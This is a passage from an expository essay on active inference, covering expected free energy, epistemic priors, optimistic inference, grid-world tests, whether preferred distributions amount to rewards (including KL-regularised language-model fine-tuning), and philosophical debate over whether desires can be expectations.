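Millidge and colleagues propose another objective, the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between the joint distribution over states and observations that the agent predicts and the one it desires. It contains the same information-gain term as *G*. It also becomes ordinary variational free energy once the agent has made the observation, so the agent can perceive and plan with one formula.

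The maze is a counterexample to their expectation that agents with this objective will explore just as agents that minimise *G* do. This objective contains an extra term that rewards unpredictable observations. When beliefs are exact, this term cancels ambiguity and leaves only risk. Risk is 1.56 for both the cue and the arm, so the agent has no preference between them.

Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that none of this makes *G* a bad objective. They limit their argument to models in which time passes in discrete steps, and leave open whether a continuous-time version could justify the information term.

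### Epistemic priors

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, recover *G* from variational free energy by changing the generative model instead of the objective. They add a preference distribution and three further factors, which they call epistemic priors:

- one makes a plan more probable if it leaves a wide range of future states open;
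- one makes a state more probable if the agent can predict what it would observe there;
- one makes an observation more probable if it would teach the agent something about the fixed but unknown features of its world, such as which arm pays.

With these factors in the model, variational free energy equals, apart from a constant, the average *G* of the agent's plans plus a complexity penalty for changing its beliefs. Minimising free energy gives a softmax over plans, in which a plan is more probable if its *G* and complexity are low and the agent was already inclined towards it. Here *G* is risk plus ambiguity minus novelty, where novelty is the expected information about the fixed features. The agent's preferences are about states.

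This answers part of the objection. An agent can perceive, learn and plan by minimising one kind of quantity, and it will seek information. But the information seeking comes from priors that theorists chose because those priors produce *G*. Millidge and colleagues asked why an agent should minimise *G*, and we can now ask why it should have these priors. The priors are also unusual because they depend on the beliefs that the inference is supposed to produce, so the agent has to solve for both together.

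### Optimistic inference

Treating planning as inference has a further problem, known as optimistic inference. The agent supposes that things will turn out as it prefers and infers which actions would fit that outcome. But supposing success also changes its beliefs about everything else that success depends on, including luck.

In the maze, standard inference multiplies the probability of each possible future by the exponential of its value. At an arm, a win has a weight of 0.5 × 7.39 and a loss 0.5 × 0.14, which add up to 3.76. The cue has a weight of 1. The agent therefore favours an arm over the cue by 3.76 to 1, although both are worth 0 on average. It also expects to win at the arm with probability 0.98, but the actual probability is 0.5.

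*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent with epistemic priors needs a separate planning correction, taken from work by Lázaro-Gredilla and others. For each time step, the correction adds the entropy of the agent's action given its current state, H[*q*(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ₋₁)], to the free energy.

Without the correction, free energy includes a term that favours keeping actions random. The added entropy cancels that term, leaving a penalty for predicting that the world will behave differently from the agent's model of it, minus the expected log preference. If the agent's predictions match its model, the penalty is zero. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected log preference, and the cue and the arm are tied again.

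Even with the correction, the arm keeps its advantage if the agent can still shift its forecast towards a win and accept the penalty. The paper's appendix equates the corrected quantity, before any epistemic terms, with the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward, divided by a scale factor. This quantity favours gambles, and it approaches expected reward only as the scale factor gets small. Shrinking the scale would not help an uncorrected agent, because its preferences would stop affecting its choice and it would fall back on its prior habits. The correction therefore makes it possible to remove the optimism, but the preferences must also be scaled down.

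The full objective of Nuijten and colleagues adds four entropies to free energy at each time step:

H[*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ₋₁] − H[*s*ₜ|*s*ₜ₋₁,*a*ₜ] + 2H[*o*ₜ|*s*ₜ,θ] − H[*o*ₜ|*s*ₜ]

Here θ stands for the fixed, unknown features of the world. The action entropy is the planning correction. The state entropy combines with the expected log preference to give the risk. One copy of H[*o*ₜ|*s*ₜ,θ] is the ambiguity, and the other combines with −H[*o*ₜ|*s*ₜ] to give minus the novelty.

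### Tests in grid worlds

Nuijten and colleagues tested these terms in three small worlds, with 1,000 episodes for each method. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid with hidden holes, and its sensors are noisier for distant squares. A scan takes one step and makes every later reading almost certain. In RockSample, the agent can check, sample or ignore three rocks of unknown quality before leaving by an exit that gives a fixed reward. Sampling a good rock brings a reward, and sampling a bad one brings a penalty. In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold among pits and a monster, and a scan makes its readings more accurate for only one step.

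| Terms added to free energy | Frozen Lake: success | RockSample: average reward | Wumpus World: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning correction and state entropy | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| An older method without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All four entropies | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In Frozen Lake, a scan leads to states with clearer observations, so an agent that avoids ambiguity will scan even if it places no value on novelty. This explains why the older method did as well as the full objective there. In RockSample, the agent learns only about one rock from a check, and later observations don't become any clearer. Only the agent with the full objective checked rocks, and it collected 98.7% of the good ones, while the others walked straight to the exit.

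These results are good evidence that the observation terms matter, but weaker evidence for the planning correction. The only method without the correction also lacked every other component, so the experiment does not show how much worse the full agent would do without it. Adding the correction alone produced small gains at most.

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries got more mixed results with an agent that had epistemic priors but no planning correction. In a T-shaped maze, it visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes, while agents without the priors never visited the cue and succeeded about half the time. They also tested agents in DoorKey, where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nine squares around it. An agent with neither addition succeeded in 4% of episodes. The planning correction alone raised this to 89%, and so did the epistemic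 priors alone, which is hard to reconcile with the later claim that proper planning needs both.

### Plans that cannot react

An agent that scores only fixed plans can also undervalue actions that would give it useful information. Suppose the coffee jar is equally likely to be in either of two glass-fronted kitchen cupboards. A plan to go to the kitchen and open the left cupboard fails half the time, and so does a plan to go there and open the right one. But on arrival the agent would see the jar and could open the correct cupboard. To take this into account, it needs to score policies, which let later actions depend on what it observes.

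Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, separated this ability from information seeking. In their Reactivity Maze, one of two positions on a ring is the goal, and a cue shows which. Leaving the cue puts the agent at a random position, so its next move must depend on where it lands. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for reaching the wrong position, and 0.33 for taking a safe exit.

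Over 100 episodes, an agent with epistemic priors and state-dependent actions reached the right goal 98% of the time. When Nuijten and de Vries kept the priors but made the agent's planned actions independent of future states, it still visited the cue every time but reached the goal in only 1% of episodes, because it couldn't plan to act on what it learned. An agent that scored fixed plans by *G* reached the goal in 12% of episodes, and sophisticated inference, an earlier active inference algorithm that searches a tree of possible future observations, reached it in 95%.

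An agent with the planning correction but no epistemic priors never visited the cue. It reached the right goal 44% of the time and averaged −0.12, although the safe exit would have given it 0.33. This may be partly because the formula for its beliefs lets its later actions depend on which goal is right, whether or not it has visited the cue, so it can plan as if it will know something that it won't.

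Nuijten and de Vries conclude that an agent without an epistemic term has no reason to seek the cue. That is true of the agents they tested, but not of every agent that maximises reward. Visiting the cue leads to a reward of 1 instead of 0.33, so an agent that correctly anticipated what it would and wouldn't know would go there. Such an agent would also check the rocks in RockSample, where checking raised the average reward from 1.00 to 4.01.

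## Is a preferred observation a reward under another name?

In the maze, we turned the values of winning and losing into a preferred distribution, *C*. We can also recover those values from *C*, since the logarithm of each probability gives its value, apart from a constant. Whether an active inference agent therefore has a reward function depends on how it uses *C*. It could seek the observations that *C* makes most probable, or it could try to make the distribution of its observations match *C* as a whole, including the improbable ones.

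### Translating preferences into rewards

Suppose an agent's preferred distribution gives coffee a probability of 0.8 and tea 0.2. We can define a reward for each drink as:

*r*(*o*) = ln *C*(*o*)

Coffee then has a reward of −0.223 and tea −1.609. Negative rewards look odd for drinks that the agent likes, but if every plan ends in one drink, only the difference of 1.386 matters. Adding 1.609 to both makes coffee worth 1.386 and tea worth nothing. To turn rewards *R* into preferences, we use:

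*C*(*o*) = exp(β*R*(*o*)) / Σ exp(β*R*(*o*′))

The sum runs over all possible observations. The positive number β, called the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the agent favours higher rewards. When β is 1, rewards of 1.386 and 0 reproduce the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.

Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, apply the translation to whole sequences of events. Let *q* be the distribution made from the agent's returns in this way. The agent's expected return then equals the average of ln *q* over the futures it predicts, plus a constant, so maximising expected return is the same as minimising the average surprisal of those futures under *q*. The same translation underlies control as inference, which Emanuel Todorov, Sergey Levine and others developed in control theory and machine learning. In Levine's version,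 as Nuijten and colleagues describe it, a preference distribution proportional to the exponentiated reward replaces the reward function, and the agent infers its plan from that distribution.

Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, suggested in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) that this part of active inference may be "just Bayesian decision theory in disguise". Bayesian decision theory is the standard account in which an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility. Utilities can always be written as log probabilities, so active inference makes no new prediction by writing them that way. It could make one if people's utilities and prior probabilities turned out to differ, or if working with probabilities led the brain to use different approximations or circuits.

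Gershman also noted that equating the probable with the good looks strange at first. Someone born into poverty may think it very probable that they will go without basic goods, but that doesn't make it any better. *C* therefore can't be an ordinary forecast, and theorists have to stipulate that its probabilities correspond to what is good for the agent.

Choices alone can't show how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its beliefs and how much from its values. For example, suppose one agent values coffee at 1 and no coffee at 0, and thinks it will get coffee with probability 0.5 in the kitchen and 0.8 at a café. Its expected values are 0.5 and 0.8, so it goes to the café. Another agent values coffee at only 0.5 but puts the probabilities at 0.67 and 0.89. Its expected values are 0.33 and 0.44, so it also goes to the café. Rosas and colleagues give the general rule for trading probability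 against value in this way, which preserves the ranking of every pair of plans.

People who design active inference agents also face some of the problems of designing rewards. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) relates hard goals to sparse rewards, which an agent seldom gets, and soft goals to dense rewards, which it gets often. Adding intermediate goals corresponds to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for progress. The paper also points out that minimising free energy alone does not produce goal-directed behaviour, because a designer still has to specify a preference distribution that the agent can usefully learn from.

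Defenders of active inference reply that reward is circular. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, use the example of going to a café for coffee. We can say that the person goes because coffee is rewarding, but if a reward is defined as whatever reinforces behaviour, then coffee counts as rewarding because the person goes. But preferences have the same problem. If our only evidence that coffee has a high probability under *C* is that the person goes to get it, then *C* explains the trip no better than reward does.

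Sajid and colleagues also say that preferences belong to the agent and not to its environment, but a reward that the agent computes internally belongs to the agent too, so this doesn't distinguish the two. They concede that "in one sense" the distinction between a reward function and a log preference is false. Their better reason for keeping them apart is that a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while an agent that matches a distribution spends time in each state in proportion to its preferred probability.

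### A sure coffee or a lottery

Suppose the woman's preferred distribution is 0.8 for coffee and 0.2 for tea. At a café, she can order a coffee and be certain to get it, or use a machine that makes coffee with probability 0.8 and tea with probability 0.2. She will recognise either drink when she tastes it.

If she maximises expected log preference, she orders the coffee, which scores ln 0.8, or −0.223, while the machine scores 0.8 × (−0.223) + 0.2 × (−1.609), or −0.500. If she minimises risk, she uses the machine. Its outcome probabilities match *C* exactly, so its divergence is zero, whereas a sure coffee has a divergence of 0.223. Under the softmax rule, she is 1.25 times as likely to use the machine as to order the coffee.

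No choice of rewards for the two drinks would make a reward maximiser behave this way. The machine's expected reward is an average of the rewards for coffee and tea, so it can't be higher than both. But the matching agent strictly prefers the machine to a sure coffee and to a sure tea (the sure tea has a divergence of 1.609). So if rewards may depend only on which drink arrives, matching a distribution is not equivalent to maximising reward.

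Gershman says that active inference favours actions with less variable outcomes. This is true of the agent he describes, which scores each plan by its own forecast. With *C* fixed at 0.8 and 0.2, the agent instead accepts a lower expected log preference to get more variable outcomes.

The lottery wins only because its uncertainty is about the hidden state, meaning which of the two drinks the machine has made, and the woman's first sip settles that. Suppose the café also sells a blend that is the same every time but tastes of coffee on 80% of sips and of tea on the rest. She knows what is in the cup but still can't predict the taste. This uncertainty counts as ambiguity, which adds 0.500 to the score.

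| Option | Expected log preference | Risk | Ambiguity | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure coffee | −0.223 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| Machine that makes coffee or tea | −0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blend that tastes of coffee or tea | −0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The agent therefore prefers the machine to the sure coffee, but prefers the sure coffee to the blend by 1.32 to 1. Yet the machine and the blend give the same tastes with the same probabilities. They differ only in epistemic value, because only tasting the machine's drink reveals a hidden state.

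This gives the modeller an uncomfortable amount of influence over what the agent does. We could describe the machine with two hidden states, coffee in the cup and tea in the cup, or with a single state, "the machine is on", that produces two possible tastes. An active inference agent would use the machine under one description and avoid it under the other, whereas a reward maximiser would order the sure coffee under both.

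An agent may also give up readily available reward to match its preferred distribution. *IncentRL* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has both a reward and a preferred distribution, with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 for two outcomes. One action produces exactly this distribution and earns nothing. The other earns a reward of 1 but always leads to the outcome with preferred probability 1/4, so its divergence from the preferred distribution is ln 4, or 1.386. The agent's score is its reward minus the divergence times a weight. It takes the reward if the weight is below 1/ln 4, about 0.72, and gives it up if the weight is higher. This is a calculation, not an experiment, but it shows that matching is a separate aim from earning reward.

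### What happens when preferences get sharper

Doubling all the rewards doesn't change a reward maximiser's choices, but it can change a matching agent's because it changes *C*. In the café, doubling the rewards raises the preferred probability of coffee from 0.8 to 0.941. The divergence is then 0.061 for the sure coffee and 0.115 for the machine, so the agent switches to the sure coffee. The switch happens when the preferred probability passes about 0.924.

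If the café had a machine that made coffee with probability 0.941, the agent would still choose it over a sure coffee. For any finite β, some lottery matches *C* perfectly, and the agent would choose that lottery over a sure cup. This preference disappears only in the limit as β grows without bound, where *C* gives coffee all the probability.

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, used this limit to work out when an active inference agent maximises reward. They assumed that *C* is concentrated on the paths with the highest possible reward, that the agent knows the reward function and the effects of its actions, and that it updates its beliefs exactly. They proved that any plan that minimises *G* then has the highest expected reward of any fixed plan. If several plans tie for the highest reward, *G* still ranks them. When the agent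 can see the state it is in, it picks the one that leaves the widest spread of future states, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping options open. When it can't, it also looks for states that produce clear observations.

Da Costa and colleagues use Bellman optimality as their criterion. A policy is Bellman optimal if, from every state and at every time, its expected future reward is at least as high as that of any other policy, so finding the best fixed plan is not enough. They proved that the standard active inference scheme meets this criterion when the agent plans one step ahead, but not in general when it plans further.

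Suppose a woman wants coffee, and the jar is equally likely to be in either of two glass-fronted kitchen cupboards. The standard scheme compares fixed plans, and a plan to open a particular cupboard works half the time. If a café has coffee on six days out of ten, she would go there under that scheme. But she can see the jar through the glass, so a policy of opening whichever cupboard holds it would get her coffee every day.

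Sophisticated inference, the recursive scheme that did well in the Reactivity Maze, avoids this mistake. It finds the best last move for every state the agent might be in by then, uses those results to find the best move before that, and so on back to the present. Da Costa and colleagues proved that, in the limit, this is the same as backward induction, which Ernst Zermelo developed in 1913 to analyse chess, so the scheme is Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps. The result also holds for agents that can't see the state directly, if their inference is exact. The published algorithm generally uses approximate inference, so the reward it earns depends on how good the approximation is.

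These proofs show that reward maximisation is a limiting case of active inference, but not that the two are the same, because in the limit the agent's preference for tea is zero. An agent with preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 is far from that limit.

### A reward that depends on the policy

Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, identify the entropy of the states the agent expects to visit as the part of *G* that no fixed reward can reproduce. They describe a policy by the probability that the agent will be in each state and take each action at each step. Expected reward is linear in these probabilities because it is the sum of each probability multiplied by its reward. The preference and ambiguity terms in *G* are also linear, but the entropy is not, because each state's contribution depends on the logarithm of its own probability.

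With the entropy term included, *G* is a convex function of the probabilities. If we blend the probabilities of two policies, the blend's *G* is no higher than the average of their *G* values. An algorithm that keeps lowering *G* will therefore not get stuck at a poor solution. This holds as long as the agent's model of the world stays fixed while it plans.

Although no fixed reward will do, we can find the reward that pushes a given policy in the right direction. If the agent can see the state, the reward for a state *s* is:

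*r*(*s*) = ln *C*(*s*) − ln *q*(*s*) − 1

Here *q*(*s*) is the probability that the agent visits *s* under its current policy. Leaving out the −1, which is the same for every state, we get these rewards for the two drinks:

| Current policy | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee 50%, tea 50% | 0.470 | −0.916 |
| Coffee 80%, tea 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee 95%, tea 5% | −0.172 | 1.386 |

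An agent that drinks too much tea gets a higher reward for coffee, and one that rarely drinks tea gets a higher reward for tea. At 80/20 the rewards are equal, and the agent has no reason to change. Its preferences are the same in all three rows.

Milosevic and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. It computes how often the current policy visits each state, works out the rewards, improves the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning step and then recalculates. They prove that after *K* rounds, the best *G* found so far exceeds the lowest possible *G* by at most a constant divided by *K*. So within each round the agent maximises a reward, with a penalty for changing its policy too quickly.

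In a test of the algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid, the agent's preferences depended on the distance to a goal. The agent planned to spread itself across the grid, while a reinforcement learning agent went straight to the goal. The reinforcement learning agent also had an entropy bonus, but such a bonus normally favours random actions, which need not lead to a wide spread of states. The experiment shows that the two objectives produce different behaviour, but it doesn't show that spreading out is better. Spreading out would be worse for an agent whose job is to reach the goal.

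The entropy term also has an odd consequence when the agent faces the same choice every day. Suppose the woman follows a fixed rota, with coffee from Monday to Thursday and tea on Friday. This gives her exactly the 80/20 mix she prefers over the week. But if *G* compares *C* with her forecast for each day separately, the rota does badly, because she always knows what she will drink. The divergence is 0.223 on each coffee day and 1.609 on Friday, which averages 0.500. Drinking coffee every day averages 0.223, and using the machine every day averages zero. She therefore favours days on which she can't predict her drink, rather than variety across the week, even though the theory started from making observations predictable.

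An objective that compared *C* with the mix over the whole week would give the rota a perfect score. Milosevic and colleagues note that designers have to make this choice for agents that plan over an unlimited future, because averaging over time before taking the entropy gives a different result from averaging afterwards.

Matching a target distribution distinguishes active inference from maximising a fixed reward, but not from everything researchers now do in reinforcement learning. Milosevic and colleagues place *G* in the same family as objectives that combine reward with exploring as many states as possible. Sajid and colleagues mention a reinforcement learning method, state marginal matching, that also tries to make the agent's states follow a target distribution.

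### Paying for information

Whether *G* is a reward also depends on whether a reward can be a function of the agent's beliefs. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) treats the agent's belief as its state, so each action has a fixed score for each belief, equal to the expected log preference plus the expected information gain. On this definition, an agent that chooses between fixed plans does maximise a reward, and it prefers the machine to the sure coffee because finding out which drink the machine made adds to its reward. But this reward counts changes in the agent's beliefs as well as how good the outcome is, and a person could value such changes or not, regardless of how much they value coffee.

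Wei, a researcher at VERSES, asks how this bonus compares with what information is worth to a reward maximiser. Suppose the jar is in one of two cupboards with solid doors, the woman can open only one, and coffee is worth 10 to her. She can expect 5 if she guesses and 10 if she can first ask someone who knows, so the answer is worth 5. A reward maximiser that plans correctly will take this into account, as in the Reactivity Maze. Gershman likewise says that a preference for information is not distinctive of active inference.

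An agent that plans as if it will never learn anything gives the answer no value. According to Wei, the standard active inference scheme plans this way but adds the information gain as a bonus. Here the bonus is ln 2, or 0.693, and it makes the agent ask, which is the right decision. But the bonus would be 0.693 whether coffee were worth 0.1 or 1,000 to her, while the actual value of the answer would be 0.05 in the first case and 500 in the second.

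Wei's main theorem puts an upper limit on how much reward each agent loses compared with the best possible reward maximiser. The limit is lower for the active inference agent, but the difference can be small. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, the bonus removes one ninth of the part of the limit that depends on information. With a discount factor of 0.99, it removes about 1%, and larger rewards make both shares smaller. Both limits describe the worst case, so a lower limit does not guarantee that the agent earns more.

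The theorem also needs strong assumptions. Every action must yield at least 2 nats of information. An observation can't yield more than the natural logarithm of the number of hidden states, so the theorem applies only to worlds with at least eight hidden states. The cue in the maze removed all uncertainty but yielded only 0.693 nats. Wei calls the assumptions conservative and adds that in many environments the uncertainty disappears within a few steps, after which all three agents behave much alike.

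Another assumption is that reward matters enough to keep the agent from being distracted by gathering information. Knowing more helps an ordinary reward maximiser on average. The information bonus also gives knowledge a drawback, because an agent that is already certain has no more information to collect. If the designer builds *C* from rewards with an inverse temperature λ, choosing by *G* amounts to maximising reward plus 1/λ times the information gain, so a high λ keeps the distraction small.

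This matters most for sophisticated inference. There the agent plans knowing that it will learn and react, so its reward forecasts already include the value of information. Adding the bonus may therefore make it gather more information than the reward justifies. Wei concludes that sophisticated inference, unlike the standard scheme, can't be regarded as an approximation to the best reward maximiser. This is compatible with the proof by Da Costa and colleagues, because in their limit the bonus only breaks ties.

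### Fine-tuning a language model

A common way of training language models combines maximising a reward with matching a distribution. Engineers first train a model to predict text, which gives it a probability *p*₀(*x*) for each reply *x* to a prompt. They then score its replies with a reward *r*(*x*) and train the model to earn more, with a penalty for moving away from where it started. The model's new distribution *p* should maximise:

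E[*r*(*x*)] − β KL[*p*(*x*) ‖ *p*₀(*x*)]

Here β is the weight of the penalty, so a high β means a weak influence of reward, the reverse of its role in *C*. The best distribution is:

*p*\*(*x*) = *p*₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rosas and colleagues set out the general identity behind this formula. To see how it works, we can solve the formula for the reward, which gives *r*(*x*) = β[ln *p*\*(*x*) − ln *p*₀(*x*) + ln *Z*]. Putting this into the objective cancels *p*₀ and leaves:

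−β KL[*p*(*x*) ‖ *p*\*(*x*)] + β ln *Z*

The second term is a constant, so maximising reward with the penalty is equivalent to minimising the divergence from *p*\*. In active inference terms, this is minimising risk with *p*\* as the preferred distribution. The formula for *p*\* also has the form of Bayes' rule, with *p*₀ as the prior and exp(*r*/β) in place of the likelihood.

Suppose a prompt has two possible replies. The model starts with a probability of 0.9 for a careless reply with a reward of 0, and 0.1 for a careful reply with a reward of 1. When β is 1, the best distribution gives the careful reply a probability of 0.23. This probability rises to 0.45 when β is 0.5, and to above 0.999 when β is 0.1. An agent that maximised the reward with no penalty would always give the careful reply.

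This is not full active inference, because the distribution covers the model's own replies and not what it will observe, and the objective includes no epistemic value. But it does show what a log preference can contain. Taking logarithms of the formula gives:

ln *p*\*(*x*) = ln *p*₀(*x*) + *r*(*x*)/β − ln *Z*

A trained model's preference for a reply comes partly from the reward and partly from how likely the model was to give that reply before training. If it now gives two replies with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, it may have started with no preference between them and learned from a reward difference of 1.386β. Or it may have started at 0.8 and 0.2 and received no reward for either. The final distribution is the same in both cases, so it can't show how much of the preference came from reward. Engineers can look up the starting distribution *p*₀ and the reward *r*, but nobody has a comparable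 record of how a person's preferences formed.

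## Can a desire be a kind of expectation?

In active inference, an agent's preferences are probabilities, and proponents often conclude that wanting something is a way of expecting it. This is hard to accept in the case of a chess player who wants to beat a much stronger opponent but expects to lose. If her desire to win is an expectation of winning, she has contradictory expectations about the game. If she expects only to lose, then on this view she has no desire to win, and we can't explain why she tries.

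### Direction of fit

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief that doesn't match the world should change, whereas a desire that doesn't match the world gives the agent a reason to change the world. Suppose a room is at 17 °C. A thermometer that reads 20 °C is wrong and needs fixing, but a thermostat set to 20 °C is working properly when it turns the heating on. The number is the same in both cases, but the cases differ in what happens when the room doesn't match it.

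The Humean theory of motivation adds that desires don't reduce to beliefs and that beliefs alone never motivate action. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, point out that someone can reject this theory and still accept the two directions of fit. A theorist who thinks the mind contains only predictions can say that some predictions are revised to fit the evidence, while others persist until action makes them true. In most such accounts, the difference is precision, the weight a prediction gets relative to sensory evidence.

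Precision doesn't help the chess player if she has only one expectation about the result. If she expects to win and gives this expectation high precision, she will ignore her opponent's record and overestimate her chances. With low precision, she will accept that she is going to lose and have nothing to motivate her to win. With medium precision, she might expect an even game, which is both a bad forecast and a weaker aim than winning.

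### The critics' case

In *What do predictive coders want?*, the philosopher Colin Klein (2018) raises a similar problem about perception. On most versions of predictive coding, we perceive whatever the brain's best current hypothesis predicts. If the prediction that drives an action were of this kind, we would act because we hallucinated that we had already reached the goal. Klein calls that "absurd". To act well, an agent has to represent both its actual situation and its progress towards the goal.

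The agent might instead predict its own actions, and could then see its situation accurately. But the right action depends on the circumstances, so the agent would need a separate prediction for each combination of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no conditions (such as whether the player has the white pieces, whether a draw would be enough and whether she is short of time) can combine in 1,024 ways. An agent that can value results doesn't need such a list, because it can work out what each option would probably lead to and compare the values.

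Klein concludes that the proposals for getting motivation out of predictive coding either don't fit the evidence or require too much computation. He also doubts that having a single process for everything counts in a theory's favour. A universal Turing machine can be very simple and still carry out any computation, but only if someone encodes its input in a very complicated way.

He later added an argument about learning, which Junker and colleagues summarise. Suppose a woman drinks because she predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". The prediction has to withstand contrary evidence, or an afternoon of thirst without water would convince her that she doesn't drink when she is thirsty. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she should give the prediction up at once. She could add an exception for contaminated water, but she would also need exceptions for everything else that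 could make drinking a bad idea. On the Humean account, she stops wanting that water, and her beliefs about what she does when she is thirsty can still follow the evidence.

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, criticise the claim by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Their main example is reaching for a mug. One state can't represent both that my hand is by my side and that I would like it to be holding the mug. Active inference deals with this by turning down the senses, which is the sensory attenuation that Brown and colleagues simulated. As Yon and colleagues describe it, the attenuation lasts until the prediction comes true and the hand is holding the mug. But people can watch their own reaching movements and correct them when something unexpected pushes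 the hand off course, which would be difficult if they had stopped taking in where the hand was.

A defender could answer that the brain turns down only the feeling of the arm and still relies on sight. That may be right, but the brain would then have one state that tracks where the hand is and another that specifies where it should go, which is the distinction the critics want. Yon and colleagues object to the claim that this distinction is missing at every level of the nervous system, but not to a single state filling both roles at some levels, such as the circuits that carry out a movement.

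They also cite addiction, where some people feel compelled to take a drug they expect no pleasure from. This case is weaker than it looks, because the two expectations can be about different things. Someone could be very confident both that they will take the drug and that they won't enjoy it, without any contradiction. A better example would be a patient in a locked ward who craves a drug and knows they can't get it, because the craving and the expectation are then about the same event, as they are for the chess player.

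### Can precision do the work of desire?

The philosopher Andy Clark accepts that one kind of state has to play both roles. As Junker and colleagues describe his view, a desire is a prediction of what we would observe if we acted in a certain way, and its motivational force is its precision. The chess player could then predict both that she will probably lose and what winning would be like if she found the right moves. These predictions don't contradict each other, because the second is conditional.

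But she has many conditional predictions. She is almost certain that she would lose if she gave away her queen, and not at all certain that any particular move would win. If precision measured her confidence, the prediction about losing would influence her more. So something other than confidence has to raise the precision of the predictions about winning. Junker and colleagues worry that theorists will assume the agent can adjust her own precisions to suit her purposes, which would leave those purposes unexplained.

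Two recent accounts try to explain where the extra weight comes from. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, propose that some predictions, called "first priors", take priority over the rest, and that agents use them to make emotional sense of their situation. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary. On this account, desire is an inference from the agent's overall emotional state to how much precision to give particular courses of action.

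Both proposals are more plausible than the idea that confidence alone motivates us. But if a prediction gets its priority from how an outcome feels to the agent rather than how likely it is, then that priority plays the role Humeans give to desire. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to call the weighted prediction one state or two.

### Separating the forecast from the preference

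The main reply to the critics is to stop treating belief and desire as a single expectation. Junker and colleagues distinguish two theories that often go by the same name. In the older one, the agent stubbornly and optimistically predicts that it will be fed, warm and safe. In the newer one, which they trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and others, the agent scores its plans by expected free energy and has a preferred distribution, *C*, in addition to its beliefs about the world.

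Suppose the player can choose a quiet opening, which gives her a 10% chance of winning, or a risky gambit, which gives her 20%. We ignore draws. Her preferred distribution gives winning a probability of 0.9. She will know the result when she sees it, so ambiguity is zero and the score *G* equals the risk.

| Opening | Forecast of winning | Average surprisal under her forecast | Average surprisal under *C* | *G* |
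|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.10 | 0.33 | 2.08 | 1.76 |
| Gambit | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.86 | 1.36 |

The gambit has the lower *G*, so she favours it by about 1.5 to 1. She expects to lose whichever opening she plays, but still has a reason to choose the one that gives her a better chance. The objection from direction of fit therefore fails against this version of active inference. Her forecast should follow the evidence, and she tries to make the world match *C*.

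Junker and colleagues make the same point with an agent that prefers to see red and lives somewhere entirely blue. As it explores, it learns to expect blue but still prefers red. They conclude that such an agent has beliefs and desires in the Humean sense. According to their paper, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer argued in 2022 that some terms in expected free energy already play the role of desires, so that an organism can have desires even if the free energy principle describes it correctly.

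Keeping separate distributions for preferences (*C*) and beliefs is not enough if both change for the same reasons. Sajid and others simulated agents that learn their preferences by counting what they observe, so that they come to prefer whatever they meet most often. Junker and colleagues point out that such an agent learns to seek out obstacles if it runs into them more often than it reaches the goal. By the same rule, a chess player who kept losing would come to prefer losing. For her to keep wanting to win, *C* has to change by a different rule from her beliefs or not change at all.

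### What remains of the original claim

The reply works because *C* isn't a forecast, but that makes it hard to keep saying that the agent expects what it wants. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston still say this in their 2022 textbook on active inference, where they write that using expected free energy gives the agent "an implicit prior belief that it will realize its preferences" (quoted by Junker and colleagues).

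The chess player has no such belief in the ordinary sense. With a softmax over the two openings, she plays the gambit about 60% of the time, so her overall forecast of winning before she chooses is 0.16. The 0.9 in *C* affects that forecast only by making the gambit more likely. She does believe that she will probably pick the better opening, and this belief is reasonable and true.

A familiar sense of "expect" fits *C* better. A teacher may expect her pupils to arrive on time and also predict, from experience, that half of them will be late. Her expectation is a standard she holds them to, and their lateness is no reason to drop it. *C* is a standard of this kind. In active inference, "belief" means a probability distribution, and a distribution can serve as a forecast or as a standard, just as 20 degrees can be a thermometer's reading or a thermostat's setting.

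So we can no longer say without qualification that an agent acts to gather evidence for its model. Choosing the gambit makes the game harder to predict, which raises the player's average surprisal under her own forecast from 0.33 to 0.50. Her average surprisal falls only under *C*. If "her model" means her forecast, the choice lowers the evidence for it on average. If it means a model in which she usually wins, the choice raises the evidence on average, but she doesn't believe that model, and her past results are strong evidence against it.

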